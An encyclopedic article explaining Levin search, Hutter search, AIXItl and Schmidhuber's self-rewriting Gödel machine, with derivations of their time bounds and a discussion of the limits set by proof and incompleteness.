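# Hutter search, Gödel machines and provably optimal self-improvement

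## Universal search, formal proof and their limits

In the theory of computation, Hutter search and the Gödel machine are two designs from the early 2000s for a general problem solver with a mathematical guarantee. They address whether one program can solve every well-defined problem about as fast as the best program for that problem, and whether such a program can rewrite its own code with a guarantee that each change is an improvement. A problem is well-defined if someone has stated in formal terms which output is right for each input. Factoring a number and computing the digits of π are well-defined problems in this sense, but writing a good novel is not.

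The computer scientists Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff showed decades ago that the answer to the first half of the question is yes for a large class of problems, with a slowdown that does not depend on the input but can be astronomically large. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, remark that such an answer would seem too good to be true. The method behind the result can be described in a few lines once some terms are defined.

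### Programs, bits and O()

Engineers had to rewire the first computers to change what they computed. According to Levin's *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), John von Neumann suggested using Alan Turing's idea of a universal machine instead. A universal machine takes a description of any other machine, called the program, as part of its input and imitates that machine step by step. The imitation is slower by a factor that depends on the program and not on the data. In Levin's construction, a program of length c multiplies the running time by c².

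A program p is a string of 0s and 1s, and its length l(p) is the number of bits. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, and each additional bit doubles the number. Theorists usually choose a code in which no program is the beginning of another. The fractions 2^-l(p) then sum to at most 1, so a machine can give every program p a share 2^-l(p) of its time, even if there are infinitely many programs.

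Running times grow with the size n of the input, and theorists mostly compare how fast they grow. They write f(n) = O(g(n)) when the ratio of f to g stays below some fixed number for all n. So 3n² + 500n + 1,000,000,000 is O(n²), which leaves out the 3, the 500n and the billion. A decent reason to ignore constant factors is that they depend partly on the machine, not only on the problem. Levin points out that a machine given a larger alphabet, with one new symbol standing for several old ones, can do the same work in a fraction of the steps.

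The factors and added costs that O() notation leaves out are called hidden constants. They still affect how long a computation takes. For example, a method that needs 1,000,000 × n steps is faster than one that needs n² only when n exceeds a million. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, warns that even 10^42 is O(1). A method is asymptotically optimal if it is as fast as the best method on large enough inputs, up to hidden constants.

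### Levin search

Levin announced his optimal search method in a 1973 paper better known for the theory now called NP-completeness. Levin recounts in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that he had run into trouble with the Soviet authorities, and that friends advised him to publish what he had quickly. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought the optimality result too abstract but agreed that it could be included. The result takes up one sentence, without proof. Lipton (2011), in *Levin's Great Discoveries*, reports that Vladimir Sazonov eventually worked out a proof.

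The theorem concerns search problems, as Levin defines them in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*. In these problems, one is given x and must find some y of comparable length with a property that a fast algorithm can check. An example is finding two smaller numbers whose product is 8,633. It takes some work to find 89 and 97, but only one multiplication to check them.

Levin search handles any such problem as follows.

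1. Run all programs side by side on the input x, and give each program p the fraction 2^-l(p) of the machine's time.
2. When a program stops with an output, check the output, and charge the checking to that program's share.
3. Halt at the first output that passes.

Suppose some program p solves the problem. Since p gets one step in every 2^l(p), the whole search ends within

search time ≤ 2^l(p) × (running time of p on x + time to check its answer).

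If another program succeeds earlier, the search ends sooner. The bound holds for every successful program at once, including the best one for the problem, and nobody needs to know which program that is.

A ten-bit program that finds and confirms the answer in 1,000 steps gets 1/1,024 of the time, so the search takes at most 1,024,000 steps. A real machine cannot start infinitely many programs at once, and *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) gives a version that doesn't need to. It starts with a limit T = 1 and tests each program p, of length l(p), for less than T × 2^-l(p) steps. If nothing works, it doubles T and starts again. The ten-bit program succeeds when T reaches 1,048,576, because its allowance is then 1,024 steps. All the rounds together take just under 2.1 million steps, about half of which are wasted on the earlier rounds.

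There is an even simpler schedule, which Hutter takes from a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Put all programs in a numbered list. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second step of those left over, program 3 on every second step of what then remains:

1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 5 …

Program number k gets 2^-k of the time. The tenth program on the list therefore gets 1/1,024, but the tenth program is not a program of ten bits. A list of all strings in order of length reaches the ten-bit strings only after more than a thousand shorter ones, and a ten-bit program would have to live on less than 2^-1000 of the time. Oddly enough, this does no harm in the asymptotic sense. Levin's better schedule is itself a program with some fixed number on the list, as Hutter observes, so the simple schedule sooner or later runs Levin search and loses only a constant factor. (He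 still recommends the better one, because in practice constants matter.)

The constant 2^l(p) is the method's weak point. For a program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, it slows the search by a factor of more than 10^30. Levin measures the difficulty of finding a candidate solution by adding the length of the program that produces it to the logarithm of the time taken, including checking, so each bit wasted by the programming language doubles the time. He doubts that the constants must be enormous, since human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet prove theorems, but he admits that this is a feeling. In 2021 he raised the then-open question of whether any hard search problem has an algorithm that cannot be made ten times faster, even on an infinite subset of inputs.

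Experience can shrink the factor. Solomonoff noticed that a solver that has seen related problems can write useful programs more briefly by reusing parts of old solutions. Saving ten bits makes the search about a thousand times faster. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the information, measured by program length, that the past data and the solution share. On their account, learning saves a solver of checkable problems time but does not expand the set of problems it can eventually solve.

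Levin search needs a way to test answers, because many programs stop at once and print wrong answers that it would otherwise return. The test also has to be quick, because every candidate answer must go through it. Writing code to pass a fixed set of unit tests fits the scheme, and so does searching for a proof with a proof checker. Other problems fit badly or not at all. If the task is to decide whether a logical formula has a solution, a program may print only "no", which leaves nothing to check. Another example, which Hutter mentions, is reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from rewards.

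### Proof as a substitute for checking

A solver that cannot check a program's answer might instead prove beforehand that the program is always correct. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which testing on examples cannot, but a machine must be able to find and recognise the proof.

A formal system makes this possible. It consists of axioms, which are the starting statements, and rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that an algorithm must be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of them an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas. A program can check a proof mechanically by comparing each line with the axioms. If no axiom matches, it searches the earlier lines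 for a pair "A" and "if A then B", where B is the line being checked. Hutter estimates that the number of checking steps grows with the square of the proof's length.

A similarly simple procedure lists all proofs. It goes through every string of symbols in order of length, runs the checker on each, and keeps those that pass. It eventually finds a proof of every provable statement, including ones such as "program p gives the specified output on every input, and never takes more than t(x) steps". This can take a very long time, because there are almost 2^(l+1) bit strings of length up to l to check.

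The search will eventually find a proof of any provable statement, but if a statement has no proof, the search runs forever with no signal that it can stop. Logicians distinguish between sets whose members a machine can list and sets for which it can also decide whether any given item is a member. The provable statements of any consistent system with enough arithmetic can be listed but not decided. A solver that looks for proofs must therefore do something useful in the meantime, such as running a slower program that it already has.

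### Two limits

For some problems there is no best program to compete with. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for certain yes-or-no problems, whenever one program finds the answer in time t(x), another finds it in time proportional to log t(x) on all but finitely many inputs, and the same then applies to the faster program. Blum's speed-up theorem allows any computable degree of improvement, not just a logarithmic one. The theorem does not depend on a particular type of computer. Blum's two axioms for a measure of resource use, which the blog post *July Edition* (2005) sets out, fit memory as well as time.

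Levin's search problems do have an optimal algorithm, up to a constant factor, because solutions can be checked quickly enough for one algorithm to match all the others. Levin also shows that no algorithm can tell whether a computable yes-or-no problem has an optimal program, so no general method can recognise problems like Blum's and exclude them, even though they are artificial. A guarantee for all well-defined problems therefore needs a narrower standard of comparison than "the best program". Hutter's standard is the best program among those with proofs of their correctness and running time.

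The proofs are also limited by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, which states that a consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem does not rule out establishing that system's consistency by other means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that mathematicians can do this for many systems. For example, a stronger system may prove it, though the same question then arises for the stronger system.

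A solver that acts on whatever it has proved needs its proof system to be sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true. Consistency is weaker, because it only rules out contradictions. For example, adding the axiom "F is inconsistent" to a sound system F gives a system that is still consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but proves a falsehood. The solver cannot obtain a general proof of soundness within its own system, because a proof of consistency would follow, which the same theorem rules out. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any such system also has statements that it can neither prove nor refute, so a fast and correct program may exist without any proof in the system that it is correct.

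### Three positions

Hutter accepts these limits and bases his 2002 algorithm on proof. Hutter search runs the fastest program proved correct, and it covers problems whose answers nobody can check quickly. It also removes Levin's factor 2^l(p) from the running time of the program it selects, but introduces other constants.

Jürgen Schmidhuber objects that the search code in Levin's and Hutter's methods never changes, so they keep whatever constant slowdown the O() notation hides. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It can also rewrite its proof searcher, so in principle it can reduce the hidden constants too. Schmidhuber concedes that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, but this does not trouble him because he thinks humans cannot do much either where no proof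 exists.

A third group disagrees with him on that last claim. Programmers often improve software without proving anything about it. They change something, run the tests and keep the change if the results are better. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 applies this method to coding agents that edit their own code. It doesn't require proof, so it can make changes that a Gödel machine could not make without one, but it also gives up the guarantee that proof provides. A test score measures an agent's performance only on the tasks in the test, and its performance on other tasks has to be inferred.

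## Hutter search, which runs the fastest program proved correct

People who design an algorithm for a well-specified task, such as computing the digits of π, usually also prove that it works, and often they can prove a good bound on its running time. If useful programs tend to come with such proofs, a solver loses little by ignoring all other programs. Hutter search ignores them, which lets it offer a guarantee for every well-defined problem. On large inputs, it is at most five times slower than any program with a proof of correctness and a proved time bound, provided that the bound is quick to compute. Nobody has to know that program, its time bound or the proofs in advance. Hutter's web page for the paper quotes a referee who called the result excellent and unexpected.

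### What the solver looks for

The user supplies p*, which is either a slow program for the problem or a formal specification of the function to compute. Hutter search, also written M_p* or just M, then looks for pairs (p, t). Here p is a program, and t is a second program that computes a time bound for the first. M accepts a pair when it finds a formal proof of the following statement:

for all inputs y, p gives the same output as p*, and p takes at most t(y) steps.

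The bound has to be a program because running time depends on the input. For a program that sorts n numbers, t might count the numbers and return 10n². The same p can be paired with several bounds, some loose and quick to compute, others tight and slow. The exact running time is always available as a bound, but finding it by running p and counting the steps takes as long as p itself, so it is of little use for deciding whether to run p.

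Levin search divides its time among all programs because it has no way to identify in advance which will succeed. Hutter search lists only programs it has proved correct, so once it has found a proof, it can give most of the machine's time to the listed program with the lowest time bound for the current input.

### Three processes

M runs three processes side by side.

- **Process A** gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs and checks each one. When a valid proof ends in the statement above for some pair (p, t), A adds the pair to a list L.
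- **Process B** gets another 10%. It computes t(x) for all the pairs on L in parallel, and gives each pair a share 2^-(l(p)+l(t)) of its time, as Levin search does with programs. Whenever it obtains a value below the lowest so far, it records p as the current best program.
- **Process C** gets the remaining 80%. It runs the current best program on x for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. At the start of each round it looks up the current best program again and runs it from the beginning. If the program stops within the round, C prints the output and ends all three processes.

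M runs p* until B records a better program. If p* can solve an input before A finds its first useful proof, M only runs p* with restarts, which takes at most about four times as long as running p* alone.

Suppose instead that p* would need a billion steps. C is in its round of 65,536 steps when B reports a program with a bound of 300,000. C finishes the round, which brings its total to 131,071 steps, and switches to that program. The next two rounds, of 131,072 and 262,144 steps, may both be too short for the program to finish, but it finishes by step 300,000 of the round after that. C has then used at most 824,287 steps, and since it gets 80% of the time, the whole computation takes at most about 1.03 million steps.

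The restarts limit the damage from an early bad choice, though they look wasteful. C may have started on a slow program before A found the fast one. At the end of any round, that round accounts for no more than about half of C's total effort.

### The time bound and where it comes from

Theorem 1 of Hutter's paper states that for every program p that provably computes the same function as p*, with a proved time bound t_p,

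time of M on x ≤ 5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_tp(x) + c_p.

Here time_tp(x) is the time it takes to compute the bound t_p(x). The numbers d_p and c_p depend on p and its proof but not on x.

To derive this, fix any such p and ask how long M can take. Process A first has to reach the proof. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) bit strings of length up to l, and checking one takes O(l²) steps. With a tenth of the machine's time, A adds the pair to L after a time of at most

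T_A ≤ 10 · 2^(l(proof)+1) · O(l(proof)²).

Process B then computes t_p(x), with a tenth of the machine's time multiplied by the pair's share. It has the value by

T_B ≤ T_A + 10 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) · time_tp(x).

From then on, whenever C starts a new round, it picks p or a program whose bound is even lower. Let k be the length of the round that C is in at time T_B. The earlier rounds add up to k − 1 steps, and C has had 80% of the time, so k is at most about 0.8·T_B.

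C may finish in this round or the next. The two rounds and everything before them total less than 4k steps, which take at most 4k/0.8, or 4·T_B. If C finished earlier, the time is shorter.

Otherwise t_p(x) is longer than the next round, and C has to keep doubling the round length. If K is the length of the first round that is long enough, the previous round had length K/2 and was too short, so K is at most 2·t_p(x). All the rounds up to and including this one add up to less than 2K, which is at most 4·t_p(x). Because C works at 80% of full speed, the total time is at most 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p(x).

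In every case M finishes within 4·T_B + 5·t_p(x). Multiplying out 4·T_B gives the constants:

d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p))

c_p = 40 · 2^(l(proof)+1) · O(l(proof)²)

Hutter search keeps Levin search's exponential factor but applies it only to the time needed to compute the bound on a program's running time. That computation is often tiny compared with running the program. The proof search adds another exponential term, which doesn't grow with the input. This term depends on the length of the proof rather than the length of the program, so a long program with a short proof may take less time to find than a short program with a long proof.

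The theorem holds for all competing programs at once. On moderate-sized inputs, the best guarantee may come from a mediocre program with a short proof. As the inputs grow, the best guarantee comes from faster programs with longer proofs.

Schmidhuber objects that the method proves more than it needs to. Someone who wants the factors of one particular number doesn't need a proof that a program factors every number correctly. The objection is fair for a single run, but the generality helps when the user has many inputs. Process A doesn't depend on x, so it can keep its list and continue where it left off when the next input arrives. As Hutter points out, the overhead c_p then arises only once.

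The construction also works for programs that read a continuing stream of input. M stores the stream so that C can start each new program from the beginning, and it restarts B after 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps to account for new input. This increases d_p slightly. The same bound holds for computing the digits of π, which requires no input, if time is measured as a function of the digit's position.

The derivation assumes that M can simulate a program, interrupt it and run processes in parallel without losing speed. On a sequential machine, M could instead run everything for a limited time and then restart with twice the limit. According to Hutter, this slows A and B by at most a factor of 4 and does not slow C.

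### Is the factor 5 or 1 + ε?

Publications give different factors in front of t_p(x). The 2002 paper gives 5. In it, Hutter notes that a larger share for process C lowers the factor to 4 + ε for any positive ε, but makes the constants d_p and c_p grow in proportion to 1/ε, and that he could not reduce the factor further. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine paper gives a factor below 1 + ε for the same algorithm and cites the 2002 paper for it. In his earlier paper on the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, Schmidhuber attributes the smaller factor to a personal communication from Hutter in 2002, which explains the discrepancy. Hutter's summary of his book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), also gives 1 + ε, but his course slides of the same title still give 5.

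The factor of 5 applies to the published algorithm, with its doubling rounds and 80% share of computing time. In theory, a different schedule can reduce the factor to 1 + ε.

A simple change to process C shows this. C keeps its program running without restarts and switches only when B reports a bound lower than the number of steps the current program might still need. Once B has computed t_p(x), at most t_p(x) steps remain. Each step C takes lowers this bound by one, and a switch can only lower it further. So C finishes within t_p(x) more steps, and the only remaining slowdown is the time spent on A and B. If they get 1% of the machine's time between them, the factor is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. A and B then run at a twentieth of their former speed, so the proof takes 20 times as long to find.

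The difference between 5 and 1.01 may matter to someone with very large inputs. For anyone else, c_p decides how long the computation takes.

### Multiplying matrices

Hutter illustrates the theorem with the problem of multiplying two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method uses n multiplications and n − 1 additions for each of the product's n² entries, for a total of n²(2n − 1) operations, or slightly less than 2n³. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs c·n^2.81 operations for some constant c.

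Suppose the user gives M the schoolbook method as p* and says nothing about Strassen. Process A will eventually come across a proof that Strassen's method gives the same products within its time bound. Computing that bound for a given n takes only O(log² n) steps, because n itself has only about log n digits. Theorem 1 then gives

time of M ≤ 5c·n^2.81 + O(log² n),

where the last term also covers the fixed cost of the proof search.

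Levin search does not help here because, as far as Hutter knew, verifying a product takes as long as calculating it. Even one verification would use up the time that a fast method was supposed to save, and Levin search needs many.

M would also benefit from methods that nobody has found yet. Hutter's example in 2002 was an algorithm that takes d·n²·log n steps for some constant d. If one existed, with the necessary proofs, M would take at most 5d·n²·log n plus a constant. By October 2026 OpenAI had a matrix multiplication algorithm with exponent 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the algorithm and makes it explicit. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that on November 24 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly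 9/4. This rules out Hutter's hypothetical algorithm, at least among methods built from arithmetic on the matrix entries.

The new upper bound is a good test of Theorem 1's guarantee. For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n^(9/4) is a billion, so the possible saving is a factor of about a thousand, ignoring hidden constants. An M written in 2002, whose only information about matrices was the schoolbook method, would come within a factor of 5 of the 2026 algorithm's proved time bound on large enough inputs. It would not need the proof that no better exponent exists. But it would have to search all shorter strings before reaching the correctness proof, which would be far slower than the research that found the proof.

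### The fastest program can also be short

Fast algorithms are often longer than slow ones. Strassen's method takes longer to describe than the schoolbook method, and for the problems in Blum's speed-up theorem, programs must keep getting longer as they get faster. Hutter's Theorem 2 shows that a program need not be long to be fast, if one considers only programs with proofs.

Hutter's theorem uses K''(p*), the length of the shortest program that provably computes the same function as p*. This adapts Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, to functions. Hutter requires a proof because no algorithm can even approximate the length of the shortest program that computes a given function, since it is undecidable whether a given program is the shortest for its function. A machine can approach K''(p*) from above by listing proofs and keeping the shortest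 program found so far.

By Theorem 2, some program for the same function has length at most K''(p*) + O(1) and also satisfies the time bound of Theorem 1. The proof applies Hutter search to p', the shortest program provably equivalent to p*, instead of to p* itself. The resulting program, M_p', consists of p' and the fixed-length code for the three processes, so it is only a constant number of bits longer than p'.

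The short program gets its speed by searching for a fast program while it runs. A longer program with the fast method built in avoids this search, but on large inputs that saves only a fixed number of steps, apart from the factor of 5. The fixed number may well be larger than before, because M_p' has to find a proof that the fast program matches p', and if p' is short and cryptic, that proof may be longer than a proof that it matches p*. Each additional bit of proof doubles c_p. Hutter writes that the constants of the two versions differ "slightly" (his quotation marks).

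### Correct, but not provably correct

The argument for Theorem 1 relies on the soundness of the formal system. An inconsistent system would prove every statement, including that a program that immediately prints 0 on every input is equivalent to p*. M could then run this program and print wrong answers.

A proof within the system that M always agrees with p* would therefore also prove the system consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof. Hutter credits this observation to the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas. It does not cast doubt on Theorem 1, because people who accept that the system is sound can prove M correct by reasoning from outside it, as Hutter's paper does.

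M never appears on its own list L because process A cannot find a proof that M works, even though M solves the problem and has a very good time bound. A Hutter search will therefore never switch to another Hutter search that uses the same formal system.

The observation also affects the usual summary of Theorem 2, given in the paper's abstract, that the most efficient program for a function is among the shortest programs *provably* computing it. The short, fast program in the theorem computes the function and is about as short as the shortest program that provably does so, but it has no such proof itself because it contains M.

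### Chedid's single loop

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) replaces the three parallel processes with one loop that an ordinary computer can run step by step. The loop's limit, T, starts at 2 and doubles each time. For each value of T, the loop does the following:

1. It goes through the candidate proofs f of length up to log T and writes down the first T × 2^-l(f) characters of each.
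2. If what it has written ends in the required statement about a pair (p, t_p), it spends up to T × 2^-(l(p)+l(t_p)) steps on computing t_p(x). It remembers the program with the lowest bound.
3. It runs that program for up to T steps, and halts if the program finishes.

This is easier to follow than Hutter's schedule. But the loop starts without a program, so nothing works on the problem until the first useful proof is found, whereas Hutter's process C can run p* in the meantime.

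Chedid derives a total time of O(l(f)²)·t_p(x), where f is the proof that led to the selected program, but the derivation assumes that the loop stops by the time T reaches t_p(x), and often it can't. If the bound were right, it would greatly improve on Hutter's because it has no additive constant. However, the loop writes out a 50-bit proof in full only when T reaches 50 × 2^50, which is more than 10^16, even if the program needs just a thousand steps. T must also become large enough for the loop to finish computing t_p(x). These two delays correspond to c_p and d_p·time_tp(x) in Hutter's theorem, and a complete analysis would have to include them.

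Chedid's variant is a simpler program than Hutter's original, but its guarantee is weaker, and it does worse on large inputs, where the delays matter less. It rechecks the proofs each time T doubles, so it has a factor of O(l(f)²) where Hutter's has 5. Even that factor is too optimistic, because the derivation assumes every proof is as long as the successful one, although the loop tries longer candidates as T grows.

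### Problems outside the theorem

Hutter says that Theorem 1 does not help with poorly specified problems, because a program can't be proved correct without a precise specification.

The theorem also loses much of its force when a program has a correctness proof but no good time bound that is quick to compute. Hutter's examples are the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and many numerical programs that provably converge to the right answer. (Approximate methods that guarantee a given precision within a known time cause no difficulty.) In such cases M can still use the exact running time of p as its bound. Computing this bound means running p, so time_tp(x) is about as long as the running time itself, and the theorem gives

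time of M on x ≤ (5 + d_p) × (running time of p on x) + c_p.

The huge constant d_p now multiplies the whole running time, in place of the small factor. In effect, process B runs a Levin search among the programs that A has proved correct. Unlike Levin search alone, this still covers problems whose solutions can't be checked quickly.

Hutter search never uses a program that lacks a proof, even if the program is good. Computational Complexity's blog post *Universal Search* (2003) gives the example of factoring, where the best method might be a heuristic whose correctness or running time nobody can prove. Levin search would still use that heuristic, because it can check the factors themselves. For problems like this, a user could run both methods on alternate steps and be at most twice as slow as the better one.

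Blum's problems show that the restriction to provable programs is sometimes severe. For such a problem, M itself gives the right answers, so by Blum's theorem another program is exponentially faster on all but finitely many inputs. If that program had a proof of correctness, M would match its speed up to constant factors, which is impossible when the gap keeps growing. So the formal system cannot prove that the faster program is correct.

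### AIXItl, the version for agents

Tasks in which a system learns from rewards need a different construction. In each cycle of such a task, the agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the agent's lifetime, in an environment it doesn't know in advance.

Hutter's ideal agent for this setting is AIXI. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* presents AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour, but an incomputable one. Hutter search cannot take AIXI as its specification p* because no program computes the same function, so process A would never find one.

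AIXItl is a computable substitute that Hutter described in 2000, before the paper on Hutter search. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. In every cycle, each program must produce an action and a rating, which is its estimate of how much reward it will obtain from then on. Always following the program with the highest rating would favour programs that overestimate their reward.

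Before its first action, AIXItl goes through all proofs up to length l_P and keeps only the programs it can prove never rate themselves above their true expected reward. Hutter's course slides give the time for this set-up as O(l_P²·2^l_P). Schmidhuber gives O(l_P·2^l_P), but the exponential factor dominates in both.

After the set-up, every cycle works in the same way:

1. AIXItl runs all the remaining programs, of which there are at most about 2^l, for up to t steps each.
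2. It compares their ratings.
3. It carries out the action of the program with the highest rating.

A cycle therefore takes time of order t·2^l. With l = 100, AIXItl runs up to 2^100 programs to choose a single action. Hutter search spends time searching for proofs and then runs essentially one program. AIXItl cannot settle on one program, because the highest-rated program may change from one cycle to the next as the agent gains experience, and it can only identify that program by running them all.

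Hutter's summary of the book describes AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length. The slides restrict this comparison to programs with a proof, of length at most l_P, that they do not overrate themselves. This requirement is harder to meet than the one in Hutter search. Programmers know how to prove that a sorting program sorts correctly, but to compete in AIXItl, a program must provably earn at least as much reward as it predicts. A program that plays chess brilliantly but has a proof only that it will not lose every game must rate itself low, and AIXItl will choose a weaker player with a proof that supports a higher rating.

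## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself after a proof

Hutter search can replace a slow program for the user's problem with a faster one, but it never replaces its own proof searcher. If it takes a thousand years to find a useful proof for one problem, it takes just as long to find an equally long proof for the next. Even if it found a proof that a different search order would be a million times faster, it couldn't switch to that order.

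Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for rewrites. A programmer could instead install a better searcher by hand, or add a second program that improves the searcher, but then the second program would be fixed. A third program that improved the second would be fixed too, so Schmidhuber concludes that no part of the software should be.

In his paper on the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, Schmidhuber illustrates why hidden constants matter by noting that the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre race may be only a constant factor slower than the winner.

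### One life and one measure of success

A Gödel machine has a single life of T time steps, and T may be unknown at the start. Everything in its memory at step t forms one long string of bits, the state s(t). Env(t) is the state of the world outside. The hardware turns each state into the next by a fixed rule F:

s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)).

The program, its data and its half-finished proofs are all parts of s, so the machine can overwrite its code as easily as its data. It can't overwrite a few variables, such as the clock and the current input, which only the hardware or the environment can write. On an ordinary computer, an emulator can serve as the hardware, and the machine can't rewrite the emulator either.

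The initial software, p(1), has two main parts, which share the computing time in a fixed ratio. The initial policy, e(1), reads inputs and chooses outputs, and it can be any existing problem solver. The proof searcher looks for improvements to p, which includes the policy, the searcher itself and the ratio in which they share time.

What counts as an improvement depends on the utility function. Schmidhuber's standard example is the expected sum of all rewards r from now until the end of the machine's life:

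u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here μ is the probability distribution that governs the environment. The designer may know only that μ belongs to some set of distributions. Other formal utility functions are possible, such as the worst-case reward.

This measure takes computing time into account. Suppose the task is to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the reward is 1/t for an answer after t steps. A machine that takes twice as long gets half the reward, even though the two running times are equivalent in O() notation.

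Another of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots in unfamiliar territory. Its reward is proportional to how long it survives, up to 100 years. Levin search can't handle this task because properly testing one candidate program would mean letting it control the robot for the rest of the robot's life, which would leave no time to test another.

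Schmidhuber's group had earlier built learners that modified themselves and undid any change that had not increased their rate of reward. These learners solved some difficult tasks, but nothing guaranteed that the changes they kept were the right ones. A proof could establish in advance how well a behaviour would do over a learner's whole lifetime.

### What the machine knows at the start

To prove things about itself, the machine needs a formal description of itself and its situation. The designer writes this description into p(1) as six groups of axioms.

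| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the state | The instruction pointer goes up by one at each step, unless it overflows or a certain bit signals a jump |
| Rewards | The value of inputs and the cost of computing and acting | The total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | How the world may react to outputs | The world follows some unknown but computable probability distribution |
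| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, calculus, probability, statistics and operations on bit strings | The rules for calculating an expected value |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at step 1, including p(1) | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for u above |

The initial-state axioms describe a program that contains those same axioms. The Gödel machine can reconstruct its own code the way a program that prints its own text does. Such a program stores most of its text once and uses it twice, as instructions to follow and as text to print. It therefore doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another complete copy, and so on.

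Designers have the most freedom in choosing the environment axioms. They may assume only that the world is computable, or that the current input always identifies the state of the world, or even that the world is fully predictable. Stronger assumptions make more theorems provable and can make proofs much shorter. They are also more likely to be false, in which case a valid proof may lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite. The hardware axioms carry a similar risk, since real chips make errors. Schmidhuber suggests describing the hardware probabilistically too, so that a proof establishes only that a statement is true with a certain probability.

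### Six instructions for writing proofs

Hutter search goes through all possible proofs in order of length. The Gödel machine's initial searcher instead goes through proof techniques, Schmidhuber's term for programs that write proofs. This can save an enormous amount of time, because a short program can write a very long proof, just as a short program can print a million digits of π.

A proof technique can do ordinary calculations and read any part of the state, including the code of the machine. It also has six special instructions:

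1. **get-axiom(n)** adds the n-th axiom to the current proof.
2. **apply-rule(k, m, n)** applies the k-th rule of inference to lines m and n of the proof and adds the result. If the rule doesn't fit, the machine stops the proof technique.
3. **delete-theorem(m)** removes line m to save memory. Later steps can no longer use that line.
4. **set-switchprog(m, n)** takes bits m to n of the technique's working memory as the proposed rewriting program, called *switchprog*.
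5. **check()** tests whether the last line of the proof justifies running *switchprog*. If it does, and there is still time, the switch begins.
6. **state2theorem(m, n)** reads bits m to n of the machine's current state and adds their contents to the proof as a theorem, with the time of the reading.

A proof technique can write to the proof only through these instructions, so every line is an axiom, a valid inference or an observation. The machine therefore needs no separate proof checker. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (Schmidhuber, 2005) lists only five instructions. It omits delete-theorem, which matters only when memory is short.

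The instruction state2theorem is unusual for a proof system because it turns observations into theorems. The machine can use it to reason from what its sensors have just recorded. It can also run a program and read off the result, which is sometimes quicker than deducing it from the axioms.

The state may change while the machine reads it. In Schmidhuber's example, a technique calls the instruction at step 7,770,000 to read bits 6 to 9. The instruction first checks that its own activity won't alter those bits. This takes 5,555 steps, so the new theorem gives their contents at step 7,775,555. Some parts of memory fail the check. The instruction pointer, for example, changes whenever an instruction tries to read it, so the machine has to deduce its value from the code.

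Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on this problem in practice. He built a programming system called Sleight as a platform for a Gödel machine, and describes it in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Sleight divides a program's work into tiny blocks and can interrupt it between any two of them, which gives about 50 million opportunities for self-inspection per second on a desktop computer. Normally it pauses a process while inspecting it, so that the process doesn't change during the inspection.

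Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved, but not the proofs. He was still encoding the exact rules by which the system runs, and he did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle running code that includes the theorem prover itself. Seven years earlier, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber had written that no practical Gödel machine existed and that building one would probably require a careful choice of axioms and initial proof searcher.

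### One rewrite, from proof to switch

The machine may run *switchprog* only after it has proved a target theorem. Such a theorem has the form

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

The two sides describe the same machine in the same world at time t₁ and differ only in the value of *switchbit*. If it is 1, the machine hands control to *switchprog*, and if it is 0, the present program p keeps acting and looking for other rewrites. The theorem therefore means that switching at t₁ has higher utility than continuing with p.

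Schmidhuber's simplest example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Suppose the subroutine takes 1,000 steps per use, a faster version takes 500, and installing it takes 50,000. After 100 uses, the faster version has saved as many steps as its installation took. The machine would go through the following stages.

1. The searcher tries a proof technique that happens to write the faster subroutine, along with a few instructions for installing it. The technique marks this code as *switchprog*.
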